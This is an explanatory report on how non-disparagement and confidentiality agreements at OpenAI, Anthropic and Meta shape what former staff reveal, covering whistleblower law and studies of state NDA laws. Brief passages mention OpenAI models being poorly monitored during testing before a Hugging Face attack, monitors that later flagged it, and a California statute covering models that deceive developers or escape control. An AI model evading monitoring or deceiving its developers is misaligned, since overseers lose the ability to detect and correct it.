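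All seven statements criticised conduct. One was mainly about broken commitments, and another raised them as a worry. Only two described a specific danger that the public had not heard about, and one of those, Kokotajlo's, reported what "some employees believed". These seven are a prominent sample of what former staff have said since 2024, so a less famous statement may contain something more specific.

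### Warnings that stayed inside the company

The best example of a hidden hazard at OpenAI came from a congressional letter, not a former employee's public statement. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter described two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

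If this account is right, some employees knew of a specific and serious weakness that the company had not disclosed, and the kind of harm they feared followed. During those months, outsiders would have seen no public warning and might have felt reassured. The lawmakers took the story from the New York Times, so it has been retold more than once. Employees of any large company also warn about many things, and after an accident people remember the warnings that came true.

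The former staff whom OpenAI released from their non-disparagement terms in May 2024 could hardly have warned anyone about this, because they had left at least two years before the attack and had never seen those tests. Former employees' silence is evidence about the company as it was when they worked there, and at an AI company that evidence goes out of date quickly.

Former employees were not the first to tell the public about two incidents that OpenAI had not announced. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Koch and his two co-authors support AI whistleblowers and have an interest in showing that companies conceal things, but the order of events does not depend on their opinion.

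### How many people spoke

By the end of April 2025, at least 16 former OpenAI employees had criticised the company or warned about its work under their own names. Thirteen had signed the Right to Warn letter, the court brief or both. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, and Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, objected publicly to the restructuring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the dangers of superintelligence the same day the letter came out.

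Sixteen is about 3% of the roughly 500 people who, by the LessWrong estimate, might have signed the exit agreements. This comparison gives only a rough impression, because the 500 was an outsider's guess and the 16 are people whom journalists noticed. Kokotajlo, one of the 16, never signed, and some of the others may have left after OpenAI dropped the clause. Even so, the great majority of former staff evidently did not become public critics once they were free to.

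One person is enough to reveal a hazard, so the small share who spoke matters less than whether it included the people who would have known about a danger. Many of the 16 had worked on safety, and they would have been more likely than most to look for a dangerous capability and to care if they found one. But they were also a fairly close group who spoke repeatedly. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025) points out that several of the brief's signatories had criticised OpenAI publicly before. The brief's twelve signatures are therefore weaker evidence than twelve people independently noticing the same problem would be.

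At least one person who had been free to criticise OpenAI all along defended it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, spent two years there as a contractor on the Superalignment team, with no equity and, as far as he knew, no non-disparagement agreement. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. A commenter replied that nobody would have let him into such a room without a lifelong promise of secrecy. Aaronson conceded that he could not rule this out, but thought it much simpler to suppose that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in its mission. He added that he had talked to many of the people who left, and their view of the leaders' motives was closer to his own than to the commenter's.

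This is useful evidence about whether OpenAI's staff were sincere, but much weaker evidence about hazards, because sincere people can still run a company badly. Everyone Aaronson met may have been honest about the mission at a time when hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

### What still kept people quiet

The confidentiality agreements were the most important remaining restraint. The Right to Warn signatories complained about them and about the lack of legal protection for people who report risks that no law yet covers.

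Former employees also had a financial reason to stay quiet, even after the threat to take back their equity was gone. The Right to Warn letter appeared before OpenAI loosened its rules on share sales, so the five who signed by name could not be sure they would be able to sell. As Markov described, a former employee who damages the company also reduces the value of his own shares, and no rule change could remove that problem. The loss would probably be largest for a revelation serious enough to matter to the public.

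Fear for one's career probably affects current employees more than former ones, and the dismissals of October 2026 will have increased it. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood and METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, and Korbak had been the technical contact. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but the dismissals will affect colleagues either way. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that they "could be next, without being told why".

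Friendship is harder to document as a reason for silence. Aaronson wrote of his tremendous admiration for Leike and Sutskever, who had recruited him, and described the colleagues he met as smart and earnest. People who feel that way about former colleagues may prefer to raise a worry with them privately. They may also judge the company more kindly than a stranger would, in which case their silence reflects their real opinion.

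### A letter that cost less to sign

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Only five current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, four of them anonymously.

The 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a policy that its signatories' employers also supported in public. Those who signed it revealed no secrets, criticised nobody in particular, and did so alongside over a thousand colleagues. It seems likely that many people inside AI companies are willing to express a general worry when the risk to them is small, and that the handful of public critics in 2024 was a poor indication of how many of their colleagues were uneasy.

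However, events had also changed people's minds. The letter followed the Hugging Face attack, and many signatories may have been much less worried in 2024. A long list of names is also little help in testing the hidden-hazard hypothesis, because people can call for a slowdown based on public facts alone. According to the three dismissed researchers, Wang coined the term "pacing". OpenAI endorsed the idea but still dismissed her, although the company gives a different reason for her dismissal.

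### A test without a comparison group

It is hard to measure how much criticism the non-disparagement clause had suppressed, because there is no good group to compare with the former OpenAI staff who were released from it. Some senior people with mutual agreements remained bound, but they were too few and too unlike the rest. Comparing what former staff said before and after the release is little better, because so much else happened that May. Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, and the scandal over the exit agreements gave former staff a new grievance and journalists a reason to call them. Some of the criticism that followed might have appeared even if the clause had stayed in force.

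The record still counts against one version of the hidden-hazard hypothesis, in which dozens of former employees knew in May 2024 of an obvious and imminent catastrophe and only the ban on criticism kept them quiet. After OpenAI lifted the ban, at least one of them would very probably have raised the alarm, if only by saying that regulators needed to ask about something. Instead, over the next two years, the public heard a complaint about Bing and an account of weak security. The record is much less informative about a danger that only three or four people knew of, or one that insiders could not describe without confidential details, because lifting the ban did little to free those people.

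It is also unclear how much lifting the restriction contributed to the most specific disclosure, which was what Saunders told the senators about GPT-4. He might have told them under the old terms too, since Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up his equity to speak.

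## Other technology companies' agreements and the law on speaking out

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked departing staff not to criticise it. OpenAI had lifted most of its non-disparagement clauses about five weeks earlier. Habryka said he was confident of his claim because of private information he could not share. He said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as that of OpenAI's agreements.

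### Anthropic's concealed clauses

Neel Nanda confirmed the claim from his own experience in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, where he wrote that he had signed a "concealed non-disparagement" when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. The company paid him cash to sign and did not threaten anything he had already earned. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign.

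Nanda was also the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June 2024. Anthropic released him from his confidentiality agreement only after Habryka's post, so when he signed a public complaint about such agreements, he was still bound by one he could not mention. Readers of the letter could not have known this and might well have thought he was one of the signatories freest to speak.

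Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum in early July that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included the terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and was now removing them. It would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

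A commenter replying to McCandlish's statement disputed the word "unclear", saying that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade signers to mention the clause. Habryka then asked directly whether Anthropic had used confidential non-disparagement agreements, and McCandlish answered that the company was not denying it. He added that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Nanda described his clause as "concealed", which supports the critics on this point. Until July 2024, at least some signers could not say they were bound.

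Anthropic's terms were less coercive than OpenAI's. They were also probably harder to challenge, because Anthropic paid new money for the promise, while OpenAI offered people only what they already owned. If the clauses came mainly with severance pay, most people who resigned would never have seen one. But nobody outside the company knew who had signed, and for two years an outsider could have misread Nanda's silence about Anthropic as easily as the silence of anyone who had left OpenAI.

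Permission to mention the clause was therefore a real concession. If a former Anthropic employee declines to comment, a journalist can now ask whether a contract is the reason, and the person can answer. Nanda had to ask, however, to be released from the clause itself.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further and enforced its clause. It dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in 2017. Her severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and its officers. It also required disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge. Meta told a court that she had accepted $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She says she had no reasonable alternative to signing, because she needed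 health insurance for herself and two small children after a life-threatening childbirth. Brown & Williamson had likewise pressured Wigand through his family's insurance.

Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. It accused two senior Meta executives of sexual harassment and the company of wider misconduct. A spokesperson told KQED that the book mixed old, previously reported claims with false accusations, and that Meta had dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

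Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by her lawyers, gives her side of what happened next. On 6 March Meta wrote to her publisher, warning of a defamation suit. A day later it instead filed an emergency arbitration claim based on the severance agreement. This made Meta's task easier, because the truth of the book would be no defence. Meta also asked the arbitrator to stop the publisher, which had not signed the agreement. The publisher released the book anyway, whereas CBS held back an interview in 1995 for fear of a tortious interference suit.

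The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order (Insurance Journal, 2025). Wynn-Williams had not attended the hearing, and her lawyers say Meta sent notice of it only to an email address she had not used for years. The temporary order barred her from promoting the book "on a book tour or otherwise" and from making or repeating critical comments about Meta. It also required her to retract her earlier ones. Gowen found that Meta was likely to win under the contract, but he did not decide whether the book was true.

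Four weeks later, on 9 April, she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee. The order evidently did not stop her from testifying at a formal hearing, but it may have stopped her from talking to politicians in other settings. On 31 March, Gowen refused to withdraw the order and, according to Selendy Gay, wrote that she was not permitted "informal discussions with legislators", because they could repeat her allegations to the public. Pan Macmillan's *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* claims that the order also kept her from engaging with the British Parliament at all. Pan Macmillan publishes the book, so it has an interest in the dispute.

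In the main arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, further damages, and any proceeds from book sales that resulted from the breaches. In March 2026 it asked for another $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order at a series of public events, along with its legal fees and her income from the events. At the Hay Festival in Wales that May, she sat through a panel discussion without speaking because she feared that Meta would use anything she said against her. In June Meta asked for penalties over that appearance too, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen.

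Ortutay (2026) reported that Wynn-Williams had sued Meta in federal court in California to have the order declared invalid. She lost the first ruling on 4 September 2026. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge ruled she had waited too long, because she had taken part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. The judge did not decide whether the clause is valid. The order remained in force pending the arbitrator's full hearing, which was scheduled for October 2026.

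Meta has a case against Wynn-Williams, who took a substantial payment in return for promising not to disparage the company and agreeing to settle disputes privately, and then published a book that the promise seems to forbid. Her lawyers answer that American courts almost never forbid speech before deciding that it is unlawful, and that an arbitrator should have no greater power to do so. They also point to a 2022 statement to shareholders, which Wynn-Williams says she relied on, that Meta did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct. Meta could reply that the book covers much besides such conduct. A former employee should be wary of treating a statement like this as a release from her agreement.

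The book became a bestseller, so the order did little to keep its contents secret. But by her own account, Wynn-Williams had kept to the agreement for years before 2024, so an observer who asked in 2020 whether Facebook's former policy staff had serious complaints would not have heard hers. Arbitration can also hide enforcement, because although Meta chose to publicise its ruling, another company could win a similar one without the public hearing of it.

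### What the law protects, and from whom

The United States has no general law that lets private employees reveal their employer's secrets when the public interest seems to require it. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that whistleblower laws generally protect reports to government authorities, not to the press or the public. Many cover only certain industries or kinds of wrongdoing. The laws that matter most for AI company staff differ in whom they cover and who may receive the information.

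| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission | In force since 2011 |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Anyone | Trade secrets, to report a suspected crime or other violation | Officials, a lawyer, a court under seal | In force since 2016 |
| California's law on exit agreements | Departing employees | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Anyone | Covers agreements made since 2022 |
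| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of the statute | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI staff | Security lapses, dangers, breaches of federal law | Federal officials, Congress, supervisors | A bill, not law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

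### Reports to regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule, even without proof that it silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made staff give up any reward for reporting to the agency.

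In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made no exception for reports to the agency, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. A year later the SEC had announced no action on the complaint.

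The complaint concerned OpenAI's contracts and did not describe a dangerous system. But if it was accurate, those contracts discouraged people from using one of the few outlets the law kept open to them. According to Selendy Gay, Wynn-Williams's agreement with Meta contained a similar waiver of money from claims brought by government agencies.

Rule 21F-17 helps an insider report a hidden hazard only if she can present it as a matter for investors. An engineer who finds that a model can help people make a pathogen has not necessarily found a breach of securities law. She would have to argue that the company misled investors, for instance by telling them that its safeguards worked.

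The trade secrets immunity has a similar limit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not help someone whose employer is doing something dangerous but legal, and it does not expressly cover a claim for breach of contract. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements made since May 2016. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or its lawyers' fees from that employee in a suit under the Act.

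In 2025, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to companies that train the largest AI models. These companies may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, and they may not retaliate against her for the report. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but she does not have to show that the company broke any law. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of several listed dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

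SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines these incidents mostly as events that have already caused harm, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but a product engineer who came across the same danger might not. An older California law does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to an agency. SB 53 also does not mention former employees or contractors. If courts read "employee" strictly, the statute would give little protection to the hundreds of people who have left OpenAI.

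If SB 53 had been in force in early 2024, it probably would not have protected most of the engineers who, according to Saunders, could have stolen GPT-4, because security risk was not their job. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had a better claim to protection, because the statute was in force by then and covers reports to a person with authority over the employee. They would still have had to show that they reasonably feared a catastrophe on the scale the statute requires.

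A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would cover security weaknesses that could let somebody steal an advanced system, which is close to what Saunders described, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argued that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the government, and said the bill would protect former staff as well as current ones.

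The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations had asked the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill. PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed the bill in that committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity. Until Congress passes it, a former employee not covered by SB 53 who warns of an AI danger has to seek protection under a law written for something else.

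### Legislators and courts

Courts generally do not let a confidentiality agreement between private parties override a subpoena, an official order to testify or hand over documents. Wigand gave his Mississippi deposition despite a Kentucky order meant to stop him from talking. California now voids contract terms that stop a person from testifying about alleged crimes or sexual harassment when a court, an agency or a legislature formally asks them to.

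A person who approaches a legislator without being asked has less legal protection. Federal law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a member of Congress, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the disputes over their agreements arose, and the hazard an employee wants to report may not involve fraud. Gowen's reasoning in the Meta case also shows how an arbitrator might extend an order against public criticism to a private conversation with a legislator, since the legislator could repeat it in public.

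The difference helps explain why DeNoble and Saunders gave their fullest accounts to officials who had asked for them. Witnesses can speak to a senator more safely at a hearing they were invited to than in a telephone call they make themselves.

### The press and the public

California's law on exit agreements is the main American protection in this area that covers speech to anyone. Since 2022, a separation agreement there may not stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, discrimination or other conduct she reasonably believes is illegal. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception in wording the statute supplies. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that requirement, which suggests that the legal minimum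 is short.

The same statute grew out of concern about harassment, as did the state laws of 2019 and 2020 on workplace misconduct. It still lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. A worker can therefore tell a newspaper that her manager harassed her, but not necessarily that her company's model did badly in a secret test.

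The National Labor Relations Act protects the right of ordinary staff to discuss working conditions. Selendy Gay cites a 2024 decision under the Act that went against a milder non-disparagement clause in another Meta separation agreement. The Act does not protect supervisors and managers, who often have the widest view of a company's problems.

European Union law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before that, it protected people who reported concerns about AI only if their report also involved a subject on the directive's list, such as product safety or data protection. The directive also covers former workers, and employers cannot make them sign away its protection.

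A worker who tells the press keeps that protection if she first reported to the authorities and they took no proper action, normally within three months. She also keeps it if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if she has good reason to think that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve nothing. An employee in Paris who knew that a model was about to cause a disaster could therefore go straight to a newspaper if the danger also involved a breach of the AI Act. It probably would, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

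The EU directive is less useful to an engineer in San Francisco. EU countries put it into effect through national laws, which a California court or arbitrator might give no weight when deciding whether she had broken a California contract. Most of the people who know what happens inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta work in the United States, and American law protects them much better when they write to a government agency than when they write an article.

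### Clauses that no court would enforce

These protections work only if people know about them. GAO interviewed six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers, and at least four said that overly broad or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting. Specialists said that even agreements too broad for a court to enforce have this effect. Some added that the cost of a legal fight deters people, and two said that even the fee for a lawyer's advice can. These are the opinions of people who work with whistleblowers, several of them in organisations that campaign for stronger protection. GAO did not measure how many reports the agreements prevent.

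There are better measurements of the effects of noncompetes. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. People with noncompetes were less likely to change jobs, even in states whose courts do not enforce them, and they often gave the contract as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Those who thought a lawsuit was likely gave that reason more often. The study compared people who had signed noncompetes with people who had not, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs that involve them.

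Unenforceable gag agreements probably work in a similar way, and perhaps more strongly, because people often lose nothing themselves by staying quiet about a former employer, while turning down a job means giving up a definite gain. The fear can also be rational. Wynn-Williams's clause may yet turn out to be invalid, but she has already spent more than a year and a half under an order based on it.

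### Private reports that outsiders cannot see

Lawyers often advise a former employee who knows of a danger to report it to an agency and say nothing in public. If she follows that advice, outsiders cannot distinguish her silence from that of someone with nothing to report. Wynn-Williams filed her complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and published her book eleven months later. For most of the time between, the public did not know about her allegations.

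Agencies also help keep such reports hidden. The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and pays rewards when a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million. According to GAO, 47 people received rewards in the 2024 fiscal year and 116 in 2021. The SEC does not name them or disclose which case each reward was for, so when it fines a company, outsiders usually cannot tell whether an insider prompted the investigation. This secrecy protects the people who report and probably encourages more of them to come forward.

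An agency that learned of a grave danger might be expected to act, and the public would see its action even if the source stayed secret. This is a fair reason to doubt that someone reported an obvious catastrophe years ago and nothing followed. The argument is less persuasive for AI, because the United States has no federal regulator with general authority over the safety of AI models. An agency could receive an alarming report and conclude that it had no power to stop what the report described.

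Stronger protection for private reports should therefore make public silence less informative. A safety researcher in California can now report a danger to the attorney general, so she has less reason to risk a lawsuit by going to the press. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymous and will combine the reports, so they won't identify the danger or the person who reported it, but they may give outsiders their first regular sign of whether safety staff at AI companies are reporting anything.

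## What emerged when three American states weakened the agreements

State laws on workplace misconduct provide a comparison group, which was missing when OpenAI released its former staff from their agreements. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 barred employers from using gag agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Most other states did less or nothing, so economists could compare what employees revealed in the three states with what they revealed elsewhere.

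### What the laws changed

The laws followed the #MeToo movement of late 2017, which showed that confidentiality agreements had helped to hide sexual harassment and assault. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, and Holstead and colleagues describe how the three states' laws differed.

| | California | New Jersey | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
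| In force from | 1 January 2019 | 18 March 2019 | 1 January 2020 |
| What employees may reveal | Any unlawful or potentially unlawful act in the workplace | Details of a claim of discrimination, retaliation or harassment | Alleged discrimination, harassment or retaliation, if the statement is truthful |
| Contracts affected | Those required for a job, raise or bonus, and settlements over sexual misconduct or sex discrimination | Employment contracts and settlements | Employment contracts that the employee could not negotiate |
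| Reaches employment contracts signed earlier | Yes | No | No |

Sockin and colleagues read the Illinois law as covering unlawful employment practices in general. Holstead and colleagues are probably right that it is narrower, because they quote the statute's definition, which lists only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. All three laws left trade secret protections in place.

### How the comparison works

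A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because employees' opinions of their employers also change for reasons unrelated to the law. A difference-in-differences study therefore subtracts the change in places without the law from the change in places with it:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{law}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no law}}$$

Suppose the average rating that employees give their employers falls from 3.6 stars to 3.3 in California, and from 3.5 to 3.4 in Texas over the same months. Something, perhaps a weak economy, seems to have lowered ratings by 0.1 in both states. The estimated effect of California's law is the remaining drop of 0.2. This estimate is correct only if, without the law, ratings in California would have moved in parallel with those in Texas. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether ratings in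 the two states moved together before the law.

California also introduced other measures against harassment at about the same time, such as new training requirements. To separate the law's effect from theirs, Sockin and colleagues also compared industries. A training requirement should affect construction and finance about equally, but a law on gag agreements should matter more in finance, where 70% of people reported having signed a confidentiality agreement, than in construction, where 41% did.

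Some of the comparison states had also limited such agreements. The National Women's Law Center (2020) counted eleven states that had restricted them since October 2017, though most of those laws dealt only with sexual harassment. Including these states in the comparison group would tend to make the estimates too small. Sockin and colleagues got similar results with different sets of comparison states.

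### What employees wrote about their employers

The largest study, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), uses reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars and describe the "Pros" and "Cons" in separate boxes. The paper went through several years of drafts, and the 2022 draft analysed about 3.65 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021.

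The Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, summarized the final results in *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). After the laws took effect, average ratings fell by about 6%. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the "Cons" text became about 8% longer, while the "Pros" text stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details of who they were.

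The arithmetic in the 2022 draft shows what such percentages mean. The main estimate was a drop of 0.270 stars in an industry where everyone has signed an agreement, compared with one where nobody has. In the average industry about 60% have signed, and the average rating was 3.478 stars, so the effect was:

$$\frac{0.270 \times 0.6}{3.478} \approx 4.7\%$$

That is about a sixth of a star. The increase in mentions of harassment, which the draft put at 22%, was also small in absolute terms. Before the laws, only 1.9% of reviews contained a word such as "bully" or "assault" in the "Cons" box, so the laws added about four such reviews per thousand. The great majority of reviewers still reported no harassment after the law allowed them to report it.

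Some of the change came from people who had already been willing to write reviews. Among individuals who reviewed more than one employer, the 2022 draft found that the same person's ratings were about 11% lower after the laws, so they seem to have softened what they wrote before. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the total number of reviews rose. The study is therefore better evidence that gag agreements change what people say than that they stop people from speaking at all.

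In the draft, reviewers who gave one to three stars became 23% less likely to leave out their job title, which is useful because anonymous complaints are hard to judge. Glassdoor changed its review form in December 2018, just before California's law took effect, and the new form gave some users less opportunity to leave the title blank. But the resulting shift was similar in the comparison states and in industries with few agreements, so the form change probably does not explain the result.

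The Upjohn Institute reports that ratings fell mostly at firms that already had low ratings. This suggests that job seekers had been roughly right about which employers were worse but had underestimated how bad they were. This finding is less certain than the average effect, because the 2022 draft reported more negative reviews at firms with above-average ratings.

### What reached journalists and inspectors

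Glassdoor reviews take little effort to write, and nobody checks them. Talking to a journalist or reporting an employer to an agency takes more effort, and the claims are more likely to face scrutiny. Holstead and colleagues therefore looked at business news about 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021, comparing firms headquartered in the three states with firms based elsewhere.

The average firm was the subject of 3.9 articles a quarter. After the laws, firms in the three states gained about 0.24 articles a quarter relative to the others, or roughly one a year. All of the increase was in non-financial news, mainly about legal issues, crime and corporate social responsibility. The share of non-financial articles that were negative rose by one percentage point, while the share that were positive did not change significantly. Financial news did not change significantly either. These firms'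 share prices also reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that the articles contained information that was new to investors.

It is less certain that employees were responsible for the extra news. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for references to employees or anonymous sources, and found only 0.015 more such articles per firm per quarter, or about one extra article a quarter for every 67 firms. This was a small fraction of the total increase. Journalists do not always reveal that an insider helped them, so employees' true contribution could be much larger. Some of the rest may have come from reporters who had become more interested in misconduct.

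A firm's headquarters location is also a rough guide to which employees a state law protects, since a company based in California may employ most of its staff elsewhere. This probably makes the estimate too small. The increase appeared in each of the three states separately and remained when the comparison group contained only neighbouring states, which supports the estimate.

Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In states that restricted the agreements, whistleblowers prompted significantly more inspections, and inspectors found more violations. Of the findings, this is the most relevant to hidden hazards, because it concerns physical danger that officials checked for themselves. If the additional complaints had been unfounded, inspectors would have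 found few additional violations.

In their 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues also estimated a 43% increase in OSHA inspections that began with a complaint, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase came a year after the laws, when the COVID-19 pandemic was giving employees new safety problems to complain about. They also estimated that harassment complaints to the federal agency that enforces discrimination law rose by 26%, although the rise among women alone was not statistically significant.

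### Whether workplaces got better or worse

More complaints could mean that people had become freer to speak or that their workplaces had got worse. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against the second explanation in an early draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*. They studied thirteen states that restricted the agreements between 2018 and 2020, and compared sites of the same company in states with and without such a law. Working conditions improved in the states with a law, on measures including injuries, violations and hours worked. Companies there also filled vacancies faster.

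One study found more violations and another found better conditions. Both findings can be true if frightened employers fixed some problems while inspectors, who had more tips, caught more of those that remained. But the two studies may not be measuring the same thing, and other evidence on whether complaints lead to improvement is mixed. deHaan and colleagues cite research in which employers did not improve safety after employees complained about it on Glassdoor.

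The draft also argues that an absence of complaints about an employer becomes less informative as gag agreements spread. When few employers use them, a job seeker who finds no complaints about a company can take some comfort, because unhappy staff would probably have said something. As more employers adopt them, good and bad employers alike have few public complaints. A good employer then gains little from treating people well, and a bad one can avoid the expense of improving. A company can't easily escape this by dropping its own agreement, because complaints about it would become public while those about its competitors stayed hidden, and job seekers would have no reliable way of knowing why.

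deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that job seekers have other ways to learn about a company. They can ask its staff privately, and a shrewd one might notice that a company has little praise and no complaints and suspect an agreement. Still, the argument applies quite well to AI companies. Until the middle of 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic had used concealed non-disparagement clauses, so an outsider could not have told which was better run by counting the former employees who criticised it.

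### Why it matters that only criticism increased

Before the laws, employers had higher ratings in industries where gag agreements were common. One explanation was that the agreements protected trade secrets, which made companies more profitable and therefore better places to work. The other was that they suppressed complaints. The laws left trade secrets protected but let employees talk about misconduct, and ratings then fell most where the agreements were most common. This suggests that suppressed complaints explain at least part of the difference in ratings.

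The gag agreements had mostly held back negative information. After the laws weakened them, the "Pros" text did not get longer, and the share of positive news did not rise. If the agreements had made people nervous about saying anything at all about their employers, the laws should have released praise as well as criticism. An outsider who hears only from people under such agreements will therefore get too favourable an impression, and should not assume that those who keep quiet would say much the same as those who speak.

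The pattern follows partly from the contracts themselves, because employees were already free to praise their employers. It shows that the agreements did restrain employees, but not that most of those who stayed silent were hiding a grievance. A drop of a sixth of a star justifies a slightly lower opinion of an employer, and a much larger correction would need other evidence.

Some of the people who had signed agreements wanted very much to speak. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes research on California's settlement law, the STAND Act. Survivors of harassment and assault reported isolation, difficulty finding work and fear that someone would enforce the agreement against them. The research found that the law had measurably improved survivors' lives without causing the dramatic harms its critics had predicted.

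### From misconduct at work to a dangerous product

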